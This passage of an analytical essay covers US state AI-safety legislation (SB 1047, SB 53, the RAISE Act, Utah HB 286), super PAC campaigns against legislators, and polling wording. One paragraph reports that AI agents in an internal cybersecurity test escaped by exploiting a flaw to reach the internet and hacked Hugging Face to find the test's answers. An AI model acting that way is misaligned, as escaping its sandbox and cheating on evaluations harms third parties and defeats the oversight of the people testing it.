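Wiener could not easily have met the main objection, because covering smaller models would have broken his promise to startups. Two writers who supported the bill concluded that Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were not his real ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, Scott Alexander wrote that nobody had opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models, and that critics had demanded the opposite. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Newsom had praised other AI bills for accountability and transparency, which Mowshowitz considered the main purposes of SB 1047.

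### Lobbying and the governor's interests

Newsom had other reasons to hesitate. A few days before the veto, he said of such bills, "It depends on who the last person on the call was," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The newspaper described his long friendships with technology executives, including Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, each gave over $100,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021.

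Alexander, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, wrote that Conway had apparently lobbied against it and that the governor owed him favours. He admitted that he did not fully understand Conway's motives. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that a16z had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. *Governor Newsom vetoes sweeping AI regulation SB 1047*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said observers thought lobbying and opposition from prominent members of Congress had been key factors in the veto.

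None of this proves that Newsom vetoed the bill as a favour. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, but that lobbying covered dozens of other issues. That year Newsom signed a bill to restrict addictive social media feeds for children, which Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed. He also signed 17 bills on generative AI, by KQED's count. He was willing to regulate technology companies, although SB 1047 was a bigger test because it would have governed how the leading labs built their main product.

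The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that people in Sacramento could not predict the bill's effects. They may have heard many people in the industry call it dangerous and decided that a veto was safer. If so, false claims could have contributed to the veto even though Newsom did not repeat them. Some opponents had been told that they might go to jail, and a governor who discounts each charge may still conclude that a bill with so many angry opponents is a risk.

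The claims may also have reached Newsom through people he trusted. Pelosi cited Li when she opposed the bill. On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li as one of the experts who would advise the state on AI, so he evidently respected her. But there is no evidence that he accepted her reading of the shutdown clause, which Wiener had amended by then.

The Legislature had heard most of the same claims and still passed the bill by large margins, so the claims alone were not enough to defeat it. They probably hurt the bill somewhat by making it seem more extreme and divisive than it was. Newsom's interests, the members of Congress and real doubts about the approach all pushed him toward a veto, and the evidence does not show which mattered most.

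### SB 53

Soon after the veto, in a passage that Alexander quoted, Dean Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection, and transparency requirements. Wiener did something similar when he introduced SB 53 in January 2025. He told KQED that he could not wait until the summer, when Newsom's experts were due to report. The bill initially covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37–0.

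Li led the expert group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks, that the state collect incident reports, and that outsiders assess the companies' claims. They pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer, as a reason not to let companies control information about risks. They advised using computing thresholds, if at all, as a simple first filter to find developers that might need closer attention.

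Wiener rewrote his bill around these recommendations and announced the changes on July 9 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He still argued that he was only turning the labs' voluntary promises into law, and his office repeated this in another press release. In 2024 he had cited researchers who agreed with him, but he could now cite a panel that the governor had chosen, led by one of SB 1047's best-known critics.

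The duties were much lighter, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explained. Large developers had to publish a safety protocol, report serious incidents, publish a report on the risks of each new model, and say whether they could shut their models down in an emergency. The bill barred large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, but it did not forbid the release of a risky model.

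The July text gave opponents fewer provisions to attack or misread. It had no oath, no duty to shut anything down and no liability for other people's copies of a model. Its penalties were civil, and the committee's amendments gave developers 30 days to correct the least serious violations and exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less. The final law set the revenue threshold for its main duties at $500 million, so small startups had much less reason to fear it.

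The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had argued that SB 1047 would prevent the training of frontier models, and technology trade groups were "opposed unless amended", meaning that they would drop their opposition if the bill was changed. The committee summarized the general case against AI safety rules as a belief that the evidence was too limited and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. People who commented on a draft of the experts' report also doubted that there were enough qualified AI auditors. These are predictions and judgements about timing that a reader could not refute by quoting the bill.

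In July, Wiener agreed to require yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not include them, possibly in part because of the doubts about auditors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after industry lobbying.

Three months later, Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, wrote that late amendments had also narrowed who could claim protection. The July text covered a large developer's employees generally, while the final law's new protections cover only those whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Saying that SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies therefore makes the law sound broader than it is. The people who complained about this wanted a stronger law.

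The Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29–8, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. He presented it as a way to protect the public while keeping California ahead in innovation. Like SB 1047, SB 53 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and it placed its main duties on even fewer companies. If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it overlooked smaller models, he should have objected to SB 53 too.

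Newsom may have changed his mind after reading the experts' report, which accepted a limited role for computing thresholds. The more obvious explanation is that SB 53 required less of companies. It did not expose them to lawsuits for releasing a dangerous model, and the opposition was weaker. Newsom could also present the bill as the product of a process he had started. All of these things changed at once, so SB 53's success does not prove that clearer wording or better communication would have saved SB 1047.

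### What Wiener has said since

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. They had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

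Wiener told Mission Local in September that opponents had called him a "doomer" and dismissed the risks as science fiction. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said. The attack supports his warning that models could soon act dangerously on their own, but it is not evidence of whether critics had misread the shutdown clause or the rules on fine-tuning.

He also said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, which is a contested reading of the final text. The bill counted a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on it, as a safety incident only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have argued that an escape by hundreds of agents did so, and OpenAI could have replied that stealing test answers was far less serious than causing mass casualties. Nathan Calvin made a more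 defensible point when he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have required audits. The outside investigators who studied the attack could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which the state could update as threats changed. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. OpenAI's leaders, who had also opposed SB 1047, have called for a stronger SB 53.

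Voters elected Wiener to Congress in November 2026, and he has stopped describing his aims as light-touch. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in December he called for Congress to act within its first 100 days. He wanted to block AI systems from improving themselves until strong safeguards existed, limit the computing power that companies use for research and training, and create "a real regulator". These proposals do not change what SB 1047 required in 2024, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years since. Still, people who suspected in 2024 that the bill was only a first step may feel that the new proposals prove them right.

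His vocabulary seems to have changed too. In July 2024 he called the phrase "kill switch" evocative but misleading. *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes an interview he gave after the election and lists a kill switch requirement among the federal rules he supports.

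## Campaigns against lawmakers who wrote AI bills

Most of the attacks on Wiener in 2024 were about his bill. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, faced similar criticism in 2025. A super PAC with some of the same backers then spent about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress. Its harshest advertisement was about immigration, not AI.

### What critics said of the RAISE Act

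In June 2025, New York's Legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that resembled SB 1047. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. It would have required them to follow a safety protocol and barred them from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

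Opponents then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, who could still veto the bill. Chamber of Progress predicted that it would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, but a startup that had not spent $100 million on training would have had no duties under the bill to avoid by leaving the state. The group also called the bill "rushed", although Transformer had been reporting on it since January.

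The AI Alliance (2025) objected on behalf of open-source developers, calling the duties "unworkable" and predicting that leading labs would cut back their work in New York. It also expected the bill to hold back open-source models more than others. This was plausible for the largest open-source models, because the bill's ban on risky releases raised the same problem as SB 1047's ban.

Criticism from Jack Clark was especially awkward for Bores because Clark co-founded Anthropic, which often warns about the dangers of AI. Clark wrote that some of the bill's main definitions were too broad or unclear, and that a company might get no chance to correct a poor safety plan before the state acted. He thought 72 hours was too little time to report an incident when the bill defined incidents so loosely. He also warned of multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he said posed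 "a real risk to smaller companies".

Bores replied that this last claim was misleading and repeated a falsehood that lobbyists were spreading about startups. He pointed to the $100 million threshold and said courts usually save the largest fines for severe violations. He added that financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks and that the first report could be short. He rejected a guaranteed chance to correct violations because he thought it would make the law ineffective.

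Bores was right that the bill did not cover ordinary startups, but Clark may have meant companies that were small only compared with Google, and he had a point about those. The maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025). That was 10% of training costs for a company that had spent $100 million on training, but 1% for one that had spent $1 billion. Bores's answer about the courts was a prediction, and his defence of the deadline did not address the loose definition of an incident.

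Hochul signed the Act in December with amendments. The final law's revenue threshold and lower fines removed most of the basis for Clark's worry about smaller companies, though the 72-hour deadline stayed.

In public, Bores and Gounardes mostly argued that AI needed rules. When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes compared AI without safeguards to a car with no seatbelt or airbags in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". Bores and Gounardes replied in a statement from the New York State Senate (2025) that Altman was right and that this was why they had introduced the bill.

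Gounardes and Bores made their best argument in August, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had volunteered to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), they said this demonstrated the "absurdity of anti-RAISE arguments". It did make it harder to call the bill "unworkable". But like Wiener's argument about voluntary promises, it did not address complaints about fines, which the companies had not agreed to pay New York.

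Gounardes and Bores viewed the industry differently. Gounardes said that its lobbyists in Albany would "lie through their teeth", according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Bores was more hopeful. He discussed drafts with his contacts at AI companies and dropped some of the provisions they disliked most, including outside audits. A startup founder who knew him remembered warning him that these people were not his friends.

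### Leading the Future's first target

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It intended from the start to campaign against people as well as bills. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes its launch statement, in which the group promised to oppose policies that stifled innovation "and those who support that agenda".

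One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also the spokesman for Fairshake, a super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 against politicians who criticized cryptocurrency. One of Fairshake's targets, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost his seat.

In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary was likely to take the seat. The super PAC called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the AI race.

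That statement consists of predictions and value judgements, so nobody could refute it by quoting the Act. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws had some basis, because California's SB 53 and New York's Act set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company can handle that difference by meeting the shorter deadline, but conflicting rules in many states would be harder to manage.

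The first advertisement, in December, repeated the argument in stronger language. It claimed that the Act would destroy jobs in New York, "CRUSH innovation" by adding to a confusing mix of state laws, and still fail to protect the public. Hochul was then deciding how to amend the Act, so the advertisement may have been aimed at her as well as voters.

Leading the Future also tried to make Bores look like an extremist. It showed a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned founder of FTX, and asked whether he and Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". Bores had helped to host a fundraiser for Hochul that some effective altruists attended, and Bankman-Fried had once funded their movement. Bores did have support from people worried about AI, but neither that nor the fundraiser connected him to Bankman-Fried's fraud. In the last three months of 2025 he received about $420,000 from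 donors with ties to AI safety groups, and another $364,000 from employees of major AI labs.

### The advertisement about Palantir

In January 2026, the super PAC switched to attacking Bores over his past work for Palantir, a data analytics company that sells software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. A new advertisement claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations".

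Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, so the accusation could badly hurt a Democrat in Manhattan. Vlasto did not claim that the choice of subject had much to do with AI policy, saying, "We're going to run the campaign that's most effective."

Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter to the television stations and to Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that had paid for the advertisement. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, the campaign called the statements "false and defamatory" in the letter and denied that Bores had ever "enabled, worked for, or profited from supporting ICE".

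Vlasto did not withdraw the claims. He accused Bores of hypocrisy and demanded that Bores disclose which products he had worked on at Palantir and whether ICE had used them. The demand weakened the super PAC's case, because the group needed that information before it could responsibly say that Bores had built technology for ICE.

City & State had already examined Bores' record in *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026). He worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019, and by the end he was among the few people leading its work for the federal government. He said he had worked on contracts with other agencies, including the Department of Justice, but never on the ICE contract. His campaign said he had also refused a government request to add immigration work to the Justice Department contract.

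These details came mostly from Bores and his staff, but City & State reported no evidence that he had worked for ICE. Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* interviewed five current and former Palantir employees, who considered the advertisements opportunistic. Some also thought the advertisements misrepresented his work at the company.

The reporting gave less support to Bores's account of why he left. In 2022, he said he had quit when Palantir decided to renew the ICE contract without the safeguards he wanted, but the company renewed it in August 2019, five months after he had left for another job. His campaign said he had expected the renewal. He had also stayed for some time after the Intercept reported in 2017 that ICE's deportation officers could use Palantir's system, and he gave few details of how he had objected inside the company.

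Bores had spent more than four years at a company that supplied ICE, had risen to a senior position in its government business, and had left well after the work became controversial. Leading the Future could have run a damaging advertisement using only these facts. It went further and blamed him personally for the technology, without any public evidence that he was responsible.

The super PAC was also connected to Palantir through one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the company. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given money to the network's Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. That may be correct, but both affiliates were part of the same campaign to influence AI policy.

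Leading the Future also avoided the subject of AI when it supported candidates. An ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, cost the group more than $700,000 and did not mention AI. By mid-2026, its network had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

### Bores's other replies and his allies

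Bores presented the super PAC's opposition as a point in his favor. On the day it named him as a target, he wrote on X that its ideal victim was apparently someone with a master's degree in computer science, two patents and nearly a decade in the technology industry. Common Dreams reported that he accused the group of being scared of "people who understand their business regulating their business" and then posted a link for donations. Citing his credentials was a good answer to the word "uninformed", though expertise does not guarantee a good law.

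He told an audience in Washington that he simply forwarded the super PAC's threats to his constituents. Axios' *First look* reported that his campaign raised $2.2 million in 2025. Early in 2026 he published a plan for Congress that included independent safety tests for powerful models and an "AI dividend" funded by a tax on large AI companies.

In *Alex Bores* (2026), a June article for The Nation, Bores called the spending against him "a credential" and described the RAISE Act as the strongest AI safety law in the country. A year earlier, when he needed Hochul's signature, he had promoted it as "light-touch". Both descriptions can be true, since few states had any such law, but like Wiener he chose the one that suited his audience.

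Bores had rich allies too. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in November 2025 to compete with Leading the Future. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Eight months after Clark criticized the RAISE Act, his company was helping to pay for a campaign to elect Bores, who wrote it.

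Days after that donation became public, a super PAC affiliated with Public First released an advertisement saying that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. It called Bores "the only one who's stood up to them before". This was also an exaggeration, because Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember in the race, had formally added his name to the RAISE Act.

The spending grew quickly in June. By June 9, Think Big (2026) had reported spending about $6.5 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026), one of Public First's super PACs, had reported spending $3.9 million for him. Between June 15 and June 22, Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* listed more than 30 purchases supporting Bores and only one against him, a mailing that cost $70,738.

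Bores's supporters spent a total of $19 million, and Think Big spent $8 million against him, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Some of the $19 million came from groups without Anthropic's money, including $3.3 million from a super PAC started by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire. Even employees of OpenAI had given Bores $57,500, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

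Bores said on the night of the primary that his opponents had spent over $10 million, the amount he said they had promised to spend. Reporters had counted about $2 million less.

### Whether the attacks helped him

Lasher won the primary on June 23, 2026. With nearly all the votes counted, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) gave these results:

Candidate | Share of the vote
---|---
Micah Lasher | 39%
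Alex Bores | 35%
Jack Schlossberg | 11%
Nina Schwalbe | 7%
George Conway | 6%

In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children.

Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also noted that the super PAC did not celebrate the result. Vlasto said only that it would continue to back candidates who wanted a national framework for AI.

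The attacks probably made Bores better known. He was competing with a grandson of John F. Kennedy and a famous critic of President Trump, and as a state assemblymember he gave reporters less reason to write about him until a $100 million super PAC targeted him. The attacks also brought him money, since Carson and Stewart had founded Public First to counter Leading the Future.

But his rise in the polls does not show what effect the advertisements had. Many candidates start a crowded race in single digits and gain support as voters learn who they are. Bores had also raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign, before the super PAC named him. By June, voters had seen $19 million of advertising in his favour, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the attacks. Calvin was also not a neutral observer, because Encode had supported the RAISE Act.

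Bores's defeat also does not show that the attacks worked. Lasher had the support of Hochul and of Nadler, his former boss. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, more than Think Big spent against Bores. Rogelberg reported that Lasher was expected to win. The margin was four percentage points, so either the Palantir advertisement or Bloomberg's money could have made the difference.

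Leading the Future gained little if it wanted to keep supporters of AI regulation out of Congress, because Lasher had backed the same Act and promised to pursue much the same AI policies. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, said Public First had failed too, because it had wanted to say that it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

The more important aim may have been to frighten other legislators. Adam Billen of Encode said that politicians could learn from the first advertisement what would make them a target, and from the second how unpleasant that would be. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who works on technology bills, said before the primary that she and colleagues in other states were watching the race. "It's terrifying," she said, but added that the pressure had also made them more willing to help each other.

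Such legislators could conclude from the result that it is safer for their careers to vote for AI bills but let colleagues write them. The super PAC spent millions against the man who had written the Act and left alone a rival who had only signed on to it.

### Doug Fiefia and the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, faced opposition from his own party's president. His bill, HB 286, would have required the largest AI companies to publish safety and child protection plans. It also included fines and whistleblower protections. A House committee approved it unanimously.

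On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

The memo called the bill "unfixable" but did not mention a clause or propose a change, so the claim cannot be checked against the bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill. Senator Michael McKell, who was to carry it in Utah's Senate, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns. He did not explain them when asked, according to KUER (2026).

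The memo was also hard to reconcile with President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which called for federal rules to override state ones but made an exception for child safety. Part of HB 286 was about child safety, but the exception did not clearly cover the bill's rules on other dangers from advanced models. The White House could have asked Fiefia to remove those rules and keep the rest, but it ruled out that compromise by calling the bill unfixable.

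Fiefia defended his bill in a speech to the House, where he described a teenager who had died by suicide after using a chatbot. According to Utah Public Radio (2026), he said the company had released the product early to beat a competitor and had not followed "their own safety protocols". The case illustrated why he wanted companies to publish their plans and keep to them, though he could not know that his bill would have prevented the death.

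Republican legislators also supported him in a joint letter, objecting to officials "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states" to give up such bills (Mintz, 2026). The letter did not save HB 286. The House majority leader moved to "circle" it, which in Utah means setting it aside, and the House never held a final vote.

After HB 286 stalled in Utah, a separate bill on companion chatbots, which simulate relationships, was still advancing, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). The White House seems to have objected to rules for the companies that develop the most advanced models, rather than to every state AI law.

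Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and made the pressure part of his campaign, criticizing AI super PACs and the technology executives who fund them. He won his primary in June, the same day Bores lost. He told Axios that he would stay focused on the same issues if he moved to the Senate.

Bores got his bill passed but lost his election. Fiefia's bill failed in Utah, where a one-sentence memo did more to stop legislation than months of lobbying had done in New York, probably because Utah's Republican leaders had to work with a Republican White House. Republican voters still chose Fiefia in his primary despite the memo.

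### Wiener's election to Congress

In November, Wiener won the San Francisco seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up. His opponent, city supervisor Connie Chan, conceded the day after the election (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026). Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, had endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

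Wiener's victory shows that a politician could write the most disputed AI bill in the country and still win a seat in Congress. But it is weak evidence that voters liked the bill, because Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for years and was known there for much besides AI. According to Rogelberg, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues in a 2026 survey of more than 6,000 people, although its importance to voters had risen more than any other issue's.

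## Whether corrections and question wording change opinion

While SB 1047 was before the Legislature and the governor, several organisations polled voters on it, and the results depended heavily on how the pollster described the bill. In early August 2024, 65 percent of voters supported it in one California poll, and 28 percent supported it in another a few days later. These polls measure how people react to a description, but not whether a correction can undo the effect of a false one. Researchers have tested corrections in experiments, including several on a false claim about health care legislation.

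### Two descriptions of SB 1047

The lower figure came from a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Adam Rosenblatt of the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters online from August 9 to 12. Rosenblatt (2024) reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that 46 percent opposed the bill, 28 percent supported it and 26 percent were neutral.

Before he mentioned the bill, Rosenblatt told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. He then described SB 1047 in three sentences. He said it would set up a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". He said small startups could face fines of "tens of millions of dollars" if they did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some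 people thought such "burdensome regulations" might drive companies and jobs out of the state. He did not say what the bill was for or give any argument in its favour.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter regulation of AI, described the bill very differently in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), which polled 1,000 Californians online on July 9. Respondents read that companies developing advanced AI would have to conduct safety tests and would be liable "if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions".

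AIPI then told respondents that supporters worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents thought the bill would create needless red tape, push companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most. After reading this, 59 percent supported the bill, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were unsure.

The version in print during the Chamber's poll, and during AIPI's July poll, was dated July 3:

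Description | July 3 text | Outcome
---|---|---
Chamber: a new state agency | The bill would have created the Frontier Model Division | Accurate
Chamber: the agency would determine how companies can develop models | The Division could issue guidance and, from 2027, change the computing thresholds, but could not approve or refuse training | Contested reading
Chamber: small startups could pay tens of millions for not implementing officials' orders | A court could impose penalties on developers of very expensive models that broke the bill's own rules | Misrepresentation
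Chamber: companies might leave | No clause could settle this | Prediction
AIPI: companies would have to conduct safety tests | Developers of covered models had to test them | Accurate, but without the thresholds
AIPI: liability for catastrophic harm without precautions | The state could probably also seek penalties before any harm | Accurate but incomplete

The sentence about startups was the Chamber's worst error. A company could have faced a first fine of $20 million only if its model had been trained with $200 million of computing power. A company that fine-tuned a model would have counted as a developer only if the fine-tuning cost at least around $30 million. Most people who read "small startup companies" would not imagine companies that spend that much.

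Garrison Lovely published the question's wording in The American Prospect. A Chamber spokesperson defended it to him by saying that it came directly from language in the bill, but this was wrong about the startups, because the July text did not mention a company's size. Wiener told Lovely that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". This was also an exaggeration, since the bill did contain a new agency and large fines.

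AIPI's survey had smaller faults, not all of which favoured the bill. In a later question, AIPI described the shutdown duty as applying to models in the developer's own possession, which was Wiener's reading of a clause that was still ambiguous in July. In another, it asked about holding developers "liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models" but left out the condition about precautions, which made the bill sound stricter than it was. Support was 73 percent for the shutdown duty and 70 percent for liability.

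### What the gap between the polls can show

The best comparison is between the Chamber's poll and one that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) took on August 4 and 5, because Wiener did not publish a new version of the bill between them. AIPI's *Poll* found 65 percent support and 25 percent opposition among 1,000 California voters. Support was 37 points higher than in the Chamber's poll. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, because the margins of error were about five points for AIPI and three for the Chamber.

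Wording probably explains most of the gap between the two polls, but nobody randomly assigned voters to one description or the other. The pollsters used different samples, and Rosenblatt asked his question after telling people about investment and jobs. He also let respondents choose "neutral", which people without an opinion might prefer to guessing.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of false statements from the effect of one-sided ones. If Rosenblatt had described the penalties correctly but left out the bill's purpose and its supporters' arguments, most respondents might still have opposed the bill or stayed neutral.

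AIPI's July survey provides a clue about which parts of the description mattered. In that survey, 74 percent of respondents supported requiring safety measures for advanced models, but only 53 percent supported creating the Frontier Model Division, the least popular of the eight provisions tested. The first thing Rosenblatt's respondents learned about the bill was that it would create a new agency.

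But a later poll suggests that the agency was not enough to turn people against the bill. After critics objected to its earlier surveys, the AI Policy Institute wrote new questions with Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047. They told respondents about safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General, and gave first the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source models. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported 62 percent support and 25 percent opposition among 1,018 likely voters on September 13 and 14.

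This poll is the most trustworthy of those on SB 1047 because a critic of the bill helped word the question. Its description of the bill was close to the final text, although it again left out the cost thresholds. Its results also make it hard to attribute AIPI's earlier majorities to favorable wording alone.

Support was less firm than these majorities suggest. In July, 59 percent supported the bill, but only 52 percent thought Newsom should sign it and 47 percent wanted their own legislators to vote for it. Opposition did not grow, but more people said they were unsure, as one would expect if many had only just heard of the bill. In the September poll, AIPI also named prominent people and groups on each side. Respondents then sided with the supporters by 48 percent to 33 percent, a much narrower margin than for the bill itself.

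The bill's co-sponsors commissioned polls with even higher figures. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported a survey of 1,136 voters nationwide, taken from September 11 to 13. It also cited a California poll with 77 percent support. The release did not include the question, so readers cannot tell whether respondents heard a fair description. The Chamber's poll had the same problem at first, because it appeared in Politico's California newsletter before the Chamber published the wording.

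The poll results also appear to conflict on who should make the rules. Rosenblatt found that 51 percent thought the federal government was best placed to set AI safety policy, against 25 percent for the states. In September, AIPI found that 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34 percent wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. Both results could be right, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want California to act while there isn't one. Rosenblatt went further than his data when he said in his summary that voters feared the bill would hurt innovation and jobs. He published no question about those fears, and he had suggested the idea to respondents himself.

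### Experiments on AI regulation

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and gave randomly chosen groups different versions of several questions. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 percent for national security testing to 78 percent for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation.

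That range partly reflects differences between the policies described, not just wording. AIPI's results on data centres are more informative because its questions described a ban on local data centres in identical words but changed the alternative. The ban drew 57 percent support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38 percent when the alternative came with safety standards and other protections. A pollster can therefore move a result by 19 points without saying anything false about the policy.

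AIPI found that 86 percent of respondents wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. It tested most policies against their strongest objection, but for this one it only asked whether people agreed, and it didn't say how the switch would work. Many of those who agreed might have objected to the version that critics of SB 1047 feared, in which a developer had to be able to shut down copies of its system on other people's computers.

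Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment on what people want from AI rules, surveying 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random, which let the researchers isolate each feature's effect. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that prioritized safety than one that prioritized innovation. Whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, made about a quarter as much difference.

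The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States. It was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, but did not depend on whether they were on the left or the right. This preference may help explain the polls on SB 1047, since AIPI presented the bill as a safety measure while the Chamber presented it as a threat to innovation. But Lundgren and Tallberg varied the policy itself, whereas the pollsters varied the description of a single bill.

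Campaigners word poll questions to suit their side of an issue. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59 percent of voters opposed putting the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the federal budget bill. Opposition was 70 percent when the question added that the moratorium could roll back protections for children, which gave respondents a reason to oppose it. Respondents were not randomly assigned to one wording or the other.

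Opponents of regulation make the same complaint about other people's polls. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticized a Blue Rose Research survey that made respondents choose between helping workers and giving incentives to technology companies "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Blue Rose also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure for which ITIF found no credible basis. ITIF was right that such a test measures how well a message persuades people, not what they already think, and the same is true of the Chamber's question.

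None of these studies gave some people an accurate description of an AI bill and others a false one, then corrected the false one. The closest evidence comes from an earlier dispute over a law.

### Correcting the "death panel" claim

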